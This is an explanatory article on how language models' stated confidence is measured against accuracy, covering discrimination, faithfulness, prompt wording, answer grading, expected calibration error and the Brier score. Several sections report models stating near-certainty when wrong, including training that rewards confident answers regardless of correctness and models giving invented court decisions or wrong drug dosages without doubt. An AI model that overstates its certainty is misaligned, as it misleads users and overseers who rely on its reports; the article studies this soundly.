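# Stated confidence and accuracy in language models: how calibration is measured, and what a correlation above 0.8 would mean

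## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster claims to be and how often that forecaster is right. Weather forecasters and statisticians worked with the idea for decades before anyone applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models' mistakes tend to read as fluently as their correct answers, so a reader who cannot check an answer has little to go on except how certain it sounds.

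Stated confidence is how sure a model says it is of an answer, as a number or in words. Asked when Barack Obama was born, a model might give a percentage, as in "1961, and I am 90% sure". It might instead hedge, using a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "possibly" or "I think", as in "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". If it answers only "1961", it makes no claim about certainty, but most readers will assume it is sure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, handle this by scoring an answer's wording as the probability a reader would give the claim based on the text alone, so an unqualified answer scores near 100%.

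Correctness is a property of one answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. No single answer can be 90% correct (Obama was born in 1961 or he wasn't), so nobody can test a claim of 90% confidence by looking at the one answer that carries it. The test needs many such answers. Collect everything the model said at confidence *c*, and a share *c* of it should be correct. With *C* for confidence and *Z* for correctness, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the condition as

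Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C*) = *C*

which has to hold at every level of confidence the model uses. Of 200 answers given at 80%, 160 should be right. If only 120 are, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 190 are, it is underconfident. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, illustrate overconfidence with a rare disease: the model attaches 95% to a wrong diagnosis when its thin knowledge of the field would justify something closer to 40%.

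A model can be miscalibrated even when its average confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a model might assign 90% confidence to half its answers and 50% to the other half, and be right 70% of the time on each half. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second. Calibration also depends on which questions are included. A model can be calibrated on trivia but not on mathematics, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

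### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The constant model assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The all-or-nothing model assigns 100% to its 70 right answers and 0% to its 30 wrong ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, because at each confidence level they use, the percentage of answers that are right equals the stated confidence.

A user who has time to check 30 answers can catch every error from the all-or-nothing model by checking the 30 marked 0%. The constant model gives every answer the same confidence, so she has to pick 30 at random, and she finds about nine errors and misses about 21. The two models differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

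Something like the constant model occurs in practice. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several confidence signals in five small models on factual and mathematical questions. On the 842 questions for which they had every signal, the models were right about 28% of the time. Stated confidence, once calibrated, stayed near that figure, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and test it never rose above 50%. It had the lowest calibration error of the signals they compared. Agreement among repeated answers had a calibration error roughly twice as large, but by their measure it distinguished right answers from wrong ones about twice as well.

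Most calibrated signals discriminate only a little between right and wrong answers, which limits their use for filtering out errors. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right from wrong about as well as published methods do. To bring the errors down to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. This result comes from a simulation, though they built it to match a calibration curve from a real model.

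The opposite failure is easier to repair. A model that gives 90% confidence whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is wrong discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, and anyone with a set of graded answers can fix it by reading "90%" as 100% and "80%" as 0%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence missed accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points. Refitting the scale on graded answers cut the gap to about 3 points or less. But refitting can't put the answers in a better order, so a correct answer still had only a 53 to 60% chance of outranking a wrong one, where random ranking would give 50%.

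Researchers fairly often confuse calibration with discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one flags its errors. They call this difference calibration, but it is discrimination. If a model with 90% accuracy always said 90%, it would be calibrated but flag no errors, as their own example of a model that always says 0.7 illustrates. They rank discrimination as less useful than calibration for deployment, while Yona and colleagues want researchers to put it first. Which of them is right depends on the decision. Someone choosing which answers to check only needs them ranked correctly by confidence, but a hospital weighing the harm of a wrong diagnosis against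 the cost of another test needs the confidence numbers to be right.

### Sources of intrinsic confidence

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in the text it generates. Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is according to some measure other than its stated confidence. Researchers compute it from token probabilities, agreement across repeated answers or the model's internal activations. The term need not imply that the model has anything like a feeling of doubt.

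A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question this gives a confidence almost for free: Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. Longer answers are messier. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

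p(*y* | *x*) = ∏ₜ p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

where *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *y*ₜ its token at step *t*. Ten tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.35, so long answers look doubtful merely for being long. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which brings the figure back to 0.9. That leaves the problem of wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it splits its probability evenly over the three, no single answer gets more than a third, although the model never wavers about the city.

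Measuring agreement across repeated answers avoids this problem by counting meanings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model 50 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. The model's confidence is the largest group's share of the answers. If 40 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 80% confident in Paris. However, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns, this method can assign high confidence to a wrong answer if the model repeats the same error across samples.

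Internal activations are the numbers a network computes while answering a question. Researchers train a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be correct, or whether repeated answers will agree. A probe can find information that never appears in the model's text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode their likely accuracy along one direction in activation space and their stated confidence along another, nearly at right angles to the first. If this holds generally, a model's activations could contain a decent estimate of its accuracy even when its stated confidence has little relation to that estimate.

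The small models that Ghosh and colleagues studied fit that picture. Agreement and probe readings correlated moderately in most tests, but stated confidence barely correlated with either. Its overall correlation was 0.086, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

### Calibration and faithfulness

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, while faithfulness compares its stated confidence with its intrinsic confidence, whether or not its answers are correct. According to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most existing work has looked at calibration.

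The 2024 definition by Yona and colleagues applies to a single claim:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Decisiveness is the reader's probability from the Obama example. Intrinsic confidence is the share of answers that do not contradict the first when the model is asked the same question 20 more times. For a response with several claims, the faithfulness score uses the average gap between the two. If the model first answers 1961, and 12 of the 20 repeats agree while eight give another year, intrinsic confidence is 0.6. A flat "1961", which readers take as certain, then scores 0.6 for faithfulness. "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" would score 1 if readers took it to mean 60%. Whether the date is correct does not affect the score.

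A model can be faithful but badly calibrated. For example, if it gives the same wrong year in all 20 repeats and states it without hedging, it is perfectly faithful. A model can also be calibrated but unfaithful, such as one that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, even though its intrinsic confidence varies from 40% to 100% between questions. If a model's intrinsic confidence is calibrated and it states that confidence faithfully, its stated confidence is calibrated too, because the two are the same number. If its intrinsic confidence is 20 points too high, a faithful statement of it is also 20 points too high.

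In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more reachable goal. A model may lack the information to tell its true beliefs from its false ones, but it already contains everything needed for a faithful report, so better training should in principle be able to produce one. The argument that this is feasible seems sound, but a faithful model still gives the user no warning when it is intrinsically certain and wrong. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge will fix.

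The distinction also matters for a reported target for language models, a correlation above 0.8 between stated and "actual" confidence. The target's meaning depends on whether "actual" refers to correctness, accuracy over groups of answers, or some intrinsic measure.

### What training does to confidence

Language models go through several stages of training, which shift their confidence in different directions. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text and is penalized for probabilities that are too high or too low. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this tends to produce calibration as a by-product, because a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could reduce its penalty by lowering that confidence, and training should make such a simple correction.

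The language model later learns from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), and the language model learns to answer confidently even when it is wrong.

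In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, models attempt problems in mathematics or programming, and software checks their answers and rewards the correct ones. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this training makes models more accurate but also pushes their confidence towards certainty, even when their answers are wrong.

### Who relies on stated confidence

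Ordinary users see only the text. In one example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model assigns a 46% probability to its chosen option, while a reader who sees only its explanation assigns 95%. In their experiments, with models from 2024 and earlier, people tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations raised their trust even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Users then usually have to decide whether to use the answer or look it up. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) gave that choice to people who had seen only the opening of a reply, such as "It is most likely", to a question about the capital of Malawi. They relied on strongly worded openings more than on weak or moderate ones.

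The same choice has worse consequences in law and medicine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to invented court decisions and wrong drug dosages that models have given without any sign of doubt, often to readers who couldn't recognize the errors.

Software agents, which are models that take actions such as searching the web or running code, also need a confidence signal to decide when to act, when to look something up and when to stop and ask a person. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the main reasons to want calibrated models, because an autonomous system has to recognise when it is too uncertain to act. Researchers who use one model to grade another's work, or to write training data for the next one, depend on the same signal, usually without checking it.

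## How a confidence number is obtained and an answer is graded

A calibration test might include the question "Which planet has the shortest day?", with the options A Earth, B Jupiter, C Mars and D Saturn. A researcher puts the question in a prompt, collects the model's answer and stated confidence, uses software to extract the confidence number, and compares the answer with an answer key. The resulting record might be "Jupiter, 90%, correct", but it depends on the method as well as the model. A different prompt or scale might have produced "Jupiter, 70%", a different parser might have found no number, and a careless grader might have marked the answer wrong.

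### Wording the question

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how much these choices matter. They audited 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models are small by current standards, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each. The main results come from ten models trained to follow instructions, and the confidence results come from five of those ten. The five tests were SST-2 (whether a film review is positive or negative), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), AG News (what a news item is about), ARC-Challenge (school science questions with four options) and MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions with ten options).

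Each model answered the same 500 questions from each test under five wordings. One was a plain instruction followed by "Answer:". The others put the instruction before the question, added three worked examples, changed the reply format, or dropped the instruction and ended with "The answer is:". On ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, the changed format was a request for step-by-step reasoning.

Even without the changed format, Mistral-7B's accuracy on SST-2 differed by 50 percentage points between its best and worst wordings. For Phi-4-mini, a model about half the size, the difference was 8 points. In general, model size did not reliably predict this difference. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five tests, and with only ten models, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. Because accuracy can vary this much with wording, a model that stated 90% confidence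 under every wording could look well calibrated under one and badly overconfident under another.

### Asking for the confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans added the line "Confidence (0-1):" to their prompts in 2022, as Xie and colleagues recount, and many later prompts are variations on it. Two papers from 2023 tested such prompts on chat models and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the numbers ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 stated were generally better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues compared a wider range of prompts and found the stated numbers much too high.

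Both findings can be true because training on human preferences distorts a chat model's token probabilities. A stated number can be more accurate than those probabilities and still be far off. *DirEAG* (2026) concludes from this work that stated confidence carries useful information but should not be treated as a calibrated probability by default.

The 2023 papers also differ from a bare "how sure are you?" in how many answers they request. A model asked for a single guess can write "Jupiter, 90%" without naming an alternative. Tian and colleagues also asked for several guesses with a probability for each, a format called top-K. The reply might be Jupiter 65%, Saturn 30%, Mars 5%. If the probabilities are to add up to no more than 100%, any probability given to Saturn leaves less for Jupiter. They found that this format improved calibration. When the numbers were also rescaled afterward,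 the calibration error was often less than half that of the models' own probabilities.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* asks for confidence in each of the four options in turn, including those the model did not choose. This shows whether the model gives low numbers to wrong answers. Asking only about the chosen answer can barely test this, because a model seldom states low confidence in an answer it has just picked. But because the four questions are separate, the four numbers may not add up to 100%.

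Researchers can ask a model for a confidence number along with the answer or in a follow-up message. Asking for both at once could change the answer, because the confidence request is already in the prompt when the model answers. A follow-up avoids this but requires a second call. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, usually give the number after both the working and the answer, as in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. By then, the model's context already contains its argument for that answer.

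Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a confidence number after the model had answered, while Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked for the answer and the number together. It is hard to tell from their results which method is better, because the two studies used different models and mostly different tests.

In either order, the number is supposed to describe the answer, but it may mostly reflect the question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on 11 models. Most gave steady values when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, but they were much worse at giving different values to answers with different meanings, such as Jupiter and Saturn. Ordinary scores can hide this weakness, as Xia and colleagues showed by simulating an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question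 and ignored the answer. It was almost perfectly calibrated and ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 83% of the time. A good score on a mixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has checked its own answer.

Whether a prompt requests confidence or likelihood also matters, at least in principle. *Calibrating LLM Judges (2025)* includes one prompt about how confident the model is and another about how likely the answer is to be correct. Only the second prompt requests the quantity that a calibration test scores.

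### Scales and round numbers

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use very few of the 101 possible numbers. Dai and Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). No model used more than 28 different numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and the most common was always 90, 95 or 100.

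Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right 85% of the time when it did. The two models were overconfident by 21 and 10 percentage points at their most common values, which look more like defaults than judgments about the particular question.

Dai and Wang changed the scale's limits to test whether the models adjusted their reports to the scale or just tended to give certain numbers. When the minimum was raised to 60, a model that adjusted to the scale should have spread its reports over 60 to 100. Instead, the reports clustered even more tightly near the top and separated right from wrong answers less well.

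In a test with a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 whole numbers were multiples of five, but those seven drew 58 to 68% of replies, depending on the model. Between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range. A parser has to discard or clip such replies, and clipping a "90" to 38 records it as complete certainty.

A coarser confidence scale helped somewhat. Dai and Wang scored how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it could do the task, with 1 as the ideal. When confidence was given on a scale from 0 to 20, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 0.82 to 0.89. The other models they tested also improved. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the worst results.

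These gains are modest, much smaller than the differences between models, and they depend on the cutoff between high and low confidence. They are also gains in discrimination, not calibration.

Some researchers don't ask the model for a number. Xie and colleagues describe work in which Chen and Mueller gave the model multiple-choice questions about its own answer and averaged the results into a score. Others let the model choose a phrase such as "fairly likely", and the researcher then has to decide what number the phrase stands for.

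Clustering also makes it harder to train a model to report better confidence numbers. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a model that mostly reports a few values explores too few alternatives for the training to work well.

### Reading the number

The next step is to convert the confidence stated in the reply into a number that a program can score. "90%", "0.9" and "90 out of 100" are easy to convert. A bare "1" is ambiguous because it means 100% on a scale from 0 to 1 but 1% on a scale from 0 to 100. Some replies, such as "Quite sure, it's Jupiter", contain no number.

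Karmakar and Chatterjee told the models to reply with only a decimal between 0 and 1, and counted how often their parser found one. After the plain wording of the question, the parser found a number in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on SST-2, 0.6% on AG News, 5% on MNLI, 21% on ARC-Challenge and 42% on MMLU-Pro. After the wording with no instruction, the same model gave a readable number at least 95% of the time on every test. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal helped, but the rate after the plain wording stayed below 80% on all five tests.

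The cause isn't clear. On the multiple-choice tests, the plain wording included an instruction to answer with only a letter, and the model may have kept following it when asked for its confidence. Replies also stopped after eight tokens, so a model that began with a sentence could have been cut off before giving the number.

Mistral-7B nearly always gave a readable confidence under one wording, but under another it almost never did on some tests. Averaging over wordings would hide this difference. Across the five tests and the four wordings that kept the usual reply format, about two thirds of its replies had a readable confidence. Dropping the unreadable replies leaves a calibration score based on an unrepresentative remainder. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore excluded any combination of model, test and wording where fewer than 80% of replies were readable. This mostly affected Mistral-7B,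 though Phi-4-mini also fell just short once, on MMLU-Pro.

### How overconfident the audited models were

On the remaining combinations, all five models stated far more confidence on MMLU-Pro than their accuracy justified. The table gives the averages. Token confidence is the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Stated confidence minus accuracy | Stated confidence minus token confidence |
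|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 78 points | 25 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 60 points | 60 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 67 points | 34 points |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 71 points | 49 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 61 points | 47 points |

Llama-3.2-3B is the most striking case. Its token probabilities averaged about 22%, almost exactly its accuracy, while it stated about 83%.

These gaps were measured on small models, not frontier models. Guessing at random among ten options gives 10%, so the audited models were not far above chance, and low accuracy leaves a lot of room for overconfidence. A model that gets 85% of a test right can be overconfident by at most 15 points on average, even if it always states 100%. On the four easier tests, the same small models' stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their token confidence and sometimes worse. The audit supports the conclusion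 that small models keep stating high confidence when a test becomes too hard for them.

When Karmakar and Chatterjee changed the confidence question to ask for a percentage, every model was still overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and the gap moved by less than 10 points for four of the five. Llama-3.2-3B's gap fell from 60 points to 32, but that drop may not mean much because only one wording still gave enough readable replies to count.

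Confidence can be calculated from token probabilities in two ways, because a model about to answer gives some probability to words like "The" rather than to a letter. Researchers can use the raw probability of a letter such as B, or B's share of the probability that goes to valid letters. Papers report both under the same name, but the two versions gave calibration errors that differed by 15 points on average. For Mistral-7B on SST-2 with the changed reply format, the error was 89 points with raw probabilities and 7 points with shares.

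### Marking the answer

The grader then checks whether "Jupiter" is correct. Suppose the model replies, "The gas giants spin fastest, and Jupiter beats Saturn, so the answer is B." A grader that looks for the answer letter at the start of the reply reads the "T" in "The" as the answer and marks it wrong.

Karmakar and Chatterjee used such a grader, and it failed when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge appeared to fall from 80% to 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When they regraded the same replies by searching for phrases like "Final answer", accuracy returned to 76%. When they instead appended "Final answer:" and made the model complete it with a single letter, accuracy reached 81%, so the original grader had caused the apparent drop. A model that stated 80% confidence on every question would have appeared 66 points overconfident under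 the original grader but well calibrated under either new method.

An error that size is easy to notice. Smaller ones are not, and they distort calibration in a predictable direction. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A grader that makes a mistake on one answer in ten, in either direction, fails 90 of the right answers and passes 10 of the wrong ones. It reports 820 correct, and the model looks 8 points overconfident. Now suppose the same model gives another 1,000 answers at 20% confidence and 200 are right. The grader passes 180 of those and 80 of the wrong ones, which makes 260, and the model looks 6 points underconfident. In general, if the true accuracy is *a* and the grader errs at random at a rate *e*,

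measured accuracy = *a* + *e*(1 − 2*a*)

so random grading errors pull every figure towards 50%.

Wrong answer keys usually make a model look more overconfident than it is. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that is right 99% of the time will score about 94%, because its right answers to those questions count as errors and its few mistakes will rarely match the faulty key. If it stated 99% confidence, it would look 5 points overconfident even though its confidence matched its true accuracy. This matters for strong models, whose stated confidence clusters at 95% and 100%, because wrong keys could account for a good part of a small measured gap between confidence and accuracy.

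Grading errors also make discrimination look worse. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, calculated the effect for a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, randomly misgrading 10% of answers reduces the measured chance of a correct ranking from 100% to 90%. By the same formula, a model at 70% drops only to 66%. Better models lose more, so grading errors make good and mediocre models look more alike than they are.

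This assumes the grading errors are random. If a grader marked too many long answers correct, and the confidence measure also rose with length, the measure would look better than it is.

### Why a long answer needs more than one number

Suppose the user asks for an essay about Jupiter instead, and the model writes twenty factual claims and adds "I am 95% sure". This could mean that about 95% of the claims are right, or that there is a 95% chance the whole essay is free of errors. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the claims are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 36%. Under either reading, the user still doesn't know which claim to look up. For that, the model needs to give a confidence for each claim, and testing those confidences requires a grade for each claim.

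Most tests of long answers use a language model to split the text into claims and check them, which is prone to the grading errors just described. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark called SALT to avoid these errors. Its tasks have long answers that a program can compute exactly, such as multiplying matrices, working out what a piece of code returns, deducing which logical statements are true, and writing out the complementary strand of a DNA sequence. The six main tasks contain almost 55,000 small units, such as one number in a matrix. A unit is correct only if it matches the answer key exactly and is in the right position.

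Even with an exact answer key, graders must choose how to compare an answer with it. If they compare position by position and a model skips one letter in a DNA sequence, everything after it shifts by one place and most of it counts as wrong. Amit and colleagues also tried realigning the model's sequence with the key, which raised accuracy. They kept the strict position-by-position rule for their main results, reasoning that a right number in the wrong place in a matrix is still an error.

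The tests covered more than 50 models and mostly used token probabilities as the measure of confidence. Within a single long answer, many models' confidence barely separated correct units from incorrect ones. A correct unit received higher confidence than an incorrect one between 45% and 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Confidence was better at separating correct from incorrect whole lines, such as rows of a matrix. A user could therefore learn which part of an answer to distrust, but not which number in that part to correct.

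Amit and colleagues also asked the models to state a confidence for each unit, and these numbers did worse than token probabilities on both calibration and discrimination, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the models and tasks differ and Amit and colleagues first rescaled the token scores using graded answers. Still, it suggests that stated numbers are not generally better than token probabilities.

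The units in a long answer are not independent either. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. To test whether early errors caused later ones, Amit and colleagues changed some of the earlier letters in the models' DNA answers and had the models write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. A confidence for each claim therefore has to take account of what the model has already written, and the 36% in the essay example, which assumed independent claims, could be much too high or much too low.

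SALT's tasks are artificial, and a DNA strand is very different from a medical report. In ordinary prose, someone has to decide where each claim begins and ends, and no program can compute the right answer in advance. Poor discrimination on SALT doesn't prove that models do equally badly on prose, but on prose it would be harder to tell whether a poor result came from the model or the grader.

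## How calibration and discrimination are scored

Once every answer has a confidence number and a grade, scoring is arithmetic. An invented set of 200 answers is enough to show how the common scores work and where they disagree. Suppose a model states only three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
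| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 40 | 14 | 35% | 15 points |

The model gets 120 of the 200 right, or 60%, while its confidence averages 76%. It is overconfident at every level, but its confidence still carries some information, because accuracy rises with it.

Most benchmarks already collect the data needed to compute these scores. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figure in any of them.

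### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The table above can be drawn as a reliability diagram, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model's points are at (90, 70), (70, 60) and (50, 35), all below the diagonal, which means it is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence.

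*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used these diagrams to compare two image classifiers. The average confidence of a small five-layer network designed in the 1990s closely matched its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. Guo and colleagues also point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point is based on, so a point based on five answers looks the same as one based on 5,000.

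Error bars help with that. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, drew them at

± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

where *a* is the accuracy of a group and *n* its number of answers. For the invented model this gives about 9 points either way at 90% confidence, 12 at 70% and 15 at 50%. Only the 20-point gap at the top is clearly too large to be chance. The gap at 70% is within its margin, and the gap at 50% is about the size of its margin.

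Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, ignoring their direction, and weights each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* the total. For the invented model,

ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.16

so stated confidence is 16 points away from accuracy on average. A related score, the maximum calibration error, takes only the largest gap, here 0.20. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

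Real models use more than three values, some of them only a few times, so researchers group neighbouring values into bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Because stated confidence is concentrated near the top of the scale, equal-width bins can leave most answers in one or two bins and almost none in the rest. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore also reports a version with the same number of answers in every bin.

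The choice of bins can change ECE. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 92% confidence and gets 98 right, then gives 100 at 98% confidence and gets 92 right. With ten equal bins, all 200 answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero even though the model is less accurate when it is more confident. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each off by 6 points, so ECE is 0.06.

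Pooling confidence levels into wider bins hides errors only when a model is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. The hypothetical model is overconfident at every level, so even with a single bin, its average confidence is 76% and its accuracy is 60%, and ECE stays at 0.16.

Narrow bins have a different problem because each contains fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 40 answers at 70% confidence, the share it gets right will typically differ from 70% by about 6 points by chance. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps above and below the stated confidence don't cancel out, and a small test makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

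### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It needs no bins. For each answer, take the difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *z* (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), square it, and average over all answers:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *z*)²

A correct answer at 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. The squared errors of the 100 answers at 90% add up to 70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 = 25. The 60 answers at 70% add 36 × 0.09 + 24 × 0.49 = 15, and the 40 answers at 50% add 0.25 each, or 10. The total is 50, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower scores are better.

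The reason for squaring has to do with incentives. A scoring rule sets a penalty for a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose a forecaster believes an answer is correct with probability *p* but states *q*. The expected penalty is

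*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. Someone who is 70% sure and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100% instead, she expects only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score, which squares the difference, gives her the lowest expected penalty when she reports her actual confidence, which is also why researchers use it as a training reward.

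The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A wrong answer at 100% confidence therefore gets an infinite penalty, compared with a Brier penalty of 1. This makes the logarithmic score awkward for stated confidence, because some models output 100% very often.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, even if the belief is inaccurate. If a model's best estimate is 90% and the true probability is 70%, reporting 90% still minimizes the expected penalty calculated from the model's own estimate.

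### Splitting the Brier score

The same algebra separates calibration from discrimination. In a group of answers with confidence *c* and accuracy *a*, the average penalty is (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*), where the first term measures miscalibration. The penalty is 0.04 + 0.21 at 90% confidence, 0.01 + 0.24 at 70%, and 0.0225 + 0.2275 at 50%. Each sum is 0.25, but the miscalibration term ranges from 0.01 to 0.04.

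Averaged over all 200 answers, the first part is

reliability = 0.5 × 0.20² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0275

The name is confusing, because a higher reliability term means worse calibration. The second part averages 0.2225 and splits again. One piece, called uncertainty, depends only on the model's overall accuracy:

uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The other, called resolution, measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall 60%:

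resolution = 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.60)² + 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.60)² + 0.2 × (0.35 − 0.60)² = 0.0175

Resolution counts in the model's favour, so

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability = 0.24 − 0.0175 + 0.0275 = 0.25

Resolution is the Brier score's measure of discrimination. A model whose confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have a resolution of 0.24, equal to its uncertainty term, so the invented model's resolution is about 7% of the maximum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that every strictly proper score can be split into a calibration part and a discrimination part. For the Brier score, the split is exact if each group contains a single confidence value, but bins that mix several values leave a small remainder.

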